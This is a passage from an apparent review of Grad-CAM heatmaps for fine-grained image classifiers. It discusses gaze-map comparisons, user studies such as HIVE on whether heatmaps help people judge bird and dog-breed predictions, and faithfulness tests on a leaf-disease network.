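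To compare these maps with Grad-CAM, they kept only the pixels with the highest map values in each photograph, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured its accuracy. They repeated this for shares of pixels from 5% to 90% and computed the area under the accuracy curve. The area was 0.716 for gaze, 0.706 for Grad-CAM and 0.702 for integrated gradients. The gap was larger with 5% of the pixels, where the classifier reached 81% accuracy using the gaze maps and about 70% using maps from the network.

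This supports the view that the pixels Grad-CAM scores highest are not the most useful ones for naming a bird, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresented the network. In one photograph, people looked at white feathers on a black wing, while the network's maps highlighted the yellow head. If the network relied on the head, the maps were accurate. Retraining measures how much information the kept pixels contain for a new classifier, which may use them differently from the original.

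Rong and colleagues also used the maps to improve a classifier that started at 85.58% accuracy. Adding crops of the highlighted regions to the training images raised accuracy to 88.00% with gaze maps and 87.68% with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM is evidently good enough for choosing a crop. In another design, a second branch of the network received the image multiplied by the map. Gaze maps raised accuracy to 86.99%, while Grad-CAM lowered it to 85.04%. Precise placement may matter more when the map dims everything outside the highlighted region, though this is only one pair of results.

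### Whether heatmaps help people judge predictions

A heatmap could fail these tests and still help someone notice that a classifier is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM on both CUB-200-2011 and ImageNet. (The other three come from networks designed to be easier to explain.)

In the main task, participants saw one photograph with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and chose the prediction they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM, this task is close to a test of class sensitivity, because participants can only guess if all four heatmaps look the same.

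In a second task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They reached only 40% accuracy on the four-option task. Both figures are main results from a study of several methods, so they are not Grad-CAM's scores on birds, but they show that an explanation can make a wrong answer more believable without helping people find the right one.

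A low score on the four-option task doesn't prove that the heatmaps were alike. Even if they differ clearly, with one highlighting the wing and another the tail, a novice who doesn't know which mark identifies the species can't choose between them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which it calls unreliable. That criticism concerns explanations that use example patches, and it applies less to a choice among four predictions.

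Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. To give them up, they wanted the alternative model to be between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

A study that included dog breeds offers a more direct comparison with having no heatmap. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's top prediction. About half of them worked with ImageNet pictures and half with Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Before each question they also saw a short definition of the label and three correctly classified examples.

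One group saw nothing more. Each of the other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from an optimised mask, a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. About 30 people used each method. The table shows each group's average accuracy.

| Extra information | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
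|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Optimised mask | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made no significant difference on the dogs. Participants' results varied widely, and a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations puts Grad-CAM's effect between a loss of about six percentage points and a gain of about four. The study therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Participants did significantly worse with the optimised masks or the similar pictures than with no extra information.

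The most informative comparison is with the prominent-object map, which shows where the dog is and contains no information about the classifier. People did as well with it as with Grad-CAM, as one would expect if the Grad-CAM maps mostly covered the whole dog.

The task was very hard. The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. Nguyen and colleagues had altered the remaining third imperceptibly to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on the dog photographs.

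The study also estimated people's accuracy on unaltered photographs, with right and wrong predictions in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, their accuracy rose from 84.79% with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.77% with a heatmap. On the dogs, people were right 76.45% of the time, compared with 81.14% for a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is at least 50%. So heatmaps seemed to help with everyday objects, which people can already recognise, but not with breeds they didn't know.

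The study also found that three commonly used scores, the pointing game and two bounding-box measures, correlated poorly with how well people judged predictions. In a separate ImageNet test with 11 AI experts, similar training images were significantly more useful than Grad-CAM.

HIVE appeared a few months later and supports the same conclusion, although its tasks were different. Elisha and colleagues' more recent user study doesn't settle the question, because its 58 participants compared three concept-based methods on ImageNet and the study didn't test Grad-CAM. These studies also gave people ordinary heatmaps that explain one class at a time, so they don't show whether a contrastive heatmap, shown with the name of the rival breed, would help.

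### Broad maps of diseased leaves

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) report a case in *AgroVisNet* that suggests a tighter heatmap is not always better. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it reached 99.52% accuracy on their photographs. Several conditions differ only in the texture or edges of the damage, so this is real fine-grained data, though the plants were photographed against a plain background under controlled light.

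On this network, Grad-CAM gave broader maps than Grad-CAM++. Mandal and colleagues multiplied 200 test pictures by their maps and ran the network on the results. Confidence fell by an average of 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful because the network uses evidence from the whole leaf.

Their explanation is plausible, since a small red spot on the map leaves out most of the evidence if mildew covers the leaf. But this measure favours broad maps. Grad-CAM++ also scored better on it in its original tests, where its maps were broader. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful on leaves.

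In the deletion test, removing pixels at random lowered the network's confidence faster than first removing the pixels the heatmap ranked highest. Random order scored 0.225, against 0.356 and 0.340 for the two methods (lower is better). Mandal and colleagues point out that cutting out one compact region leaves plenty of diseased texture elsewhere on the leaf. Random removal damages the texture everywhere at once. In the insertion test, both methods beat random order only slightly, scoring 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902.

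They also looked for blank or uniform maps and found none in the 200 pictures. This count is useful, though it comes from pictures of leaves and a network they designed themselves.

The network's mistakes look much more like the bird problem. It misclassified nine test pictures, labelling seven of them as flea-beetle damage, including four of healthy radish leaves. Flea beetles leave scattered pinholes about a millimetre wide, and ordinary scuffs on a healthy leaf can look the same. For five of the mistakes, Mandal and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for both the correct and the predicted condition, and both maps in each pair highlighted the same leaf. They take this to mean that the network used the right part of the picture but couldn't tell the conditions apart, and they recommend higher-resolution photographs. The maps can't confirm that explanation, because they don't show whether the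 network responded to the holes or to something else on the leaf.
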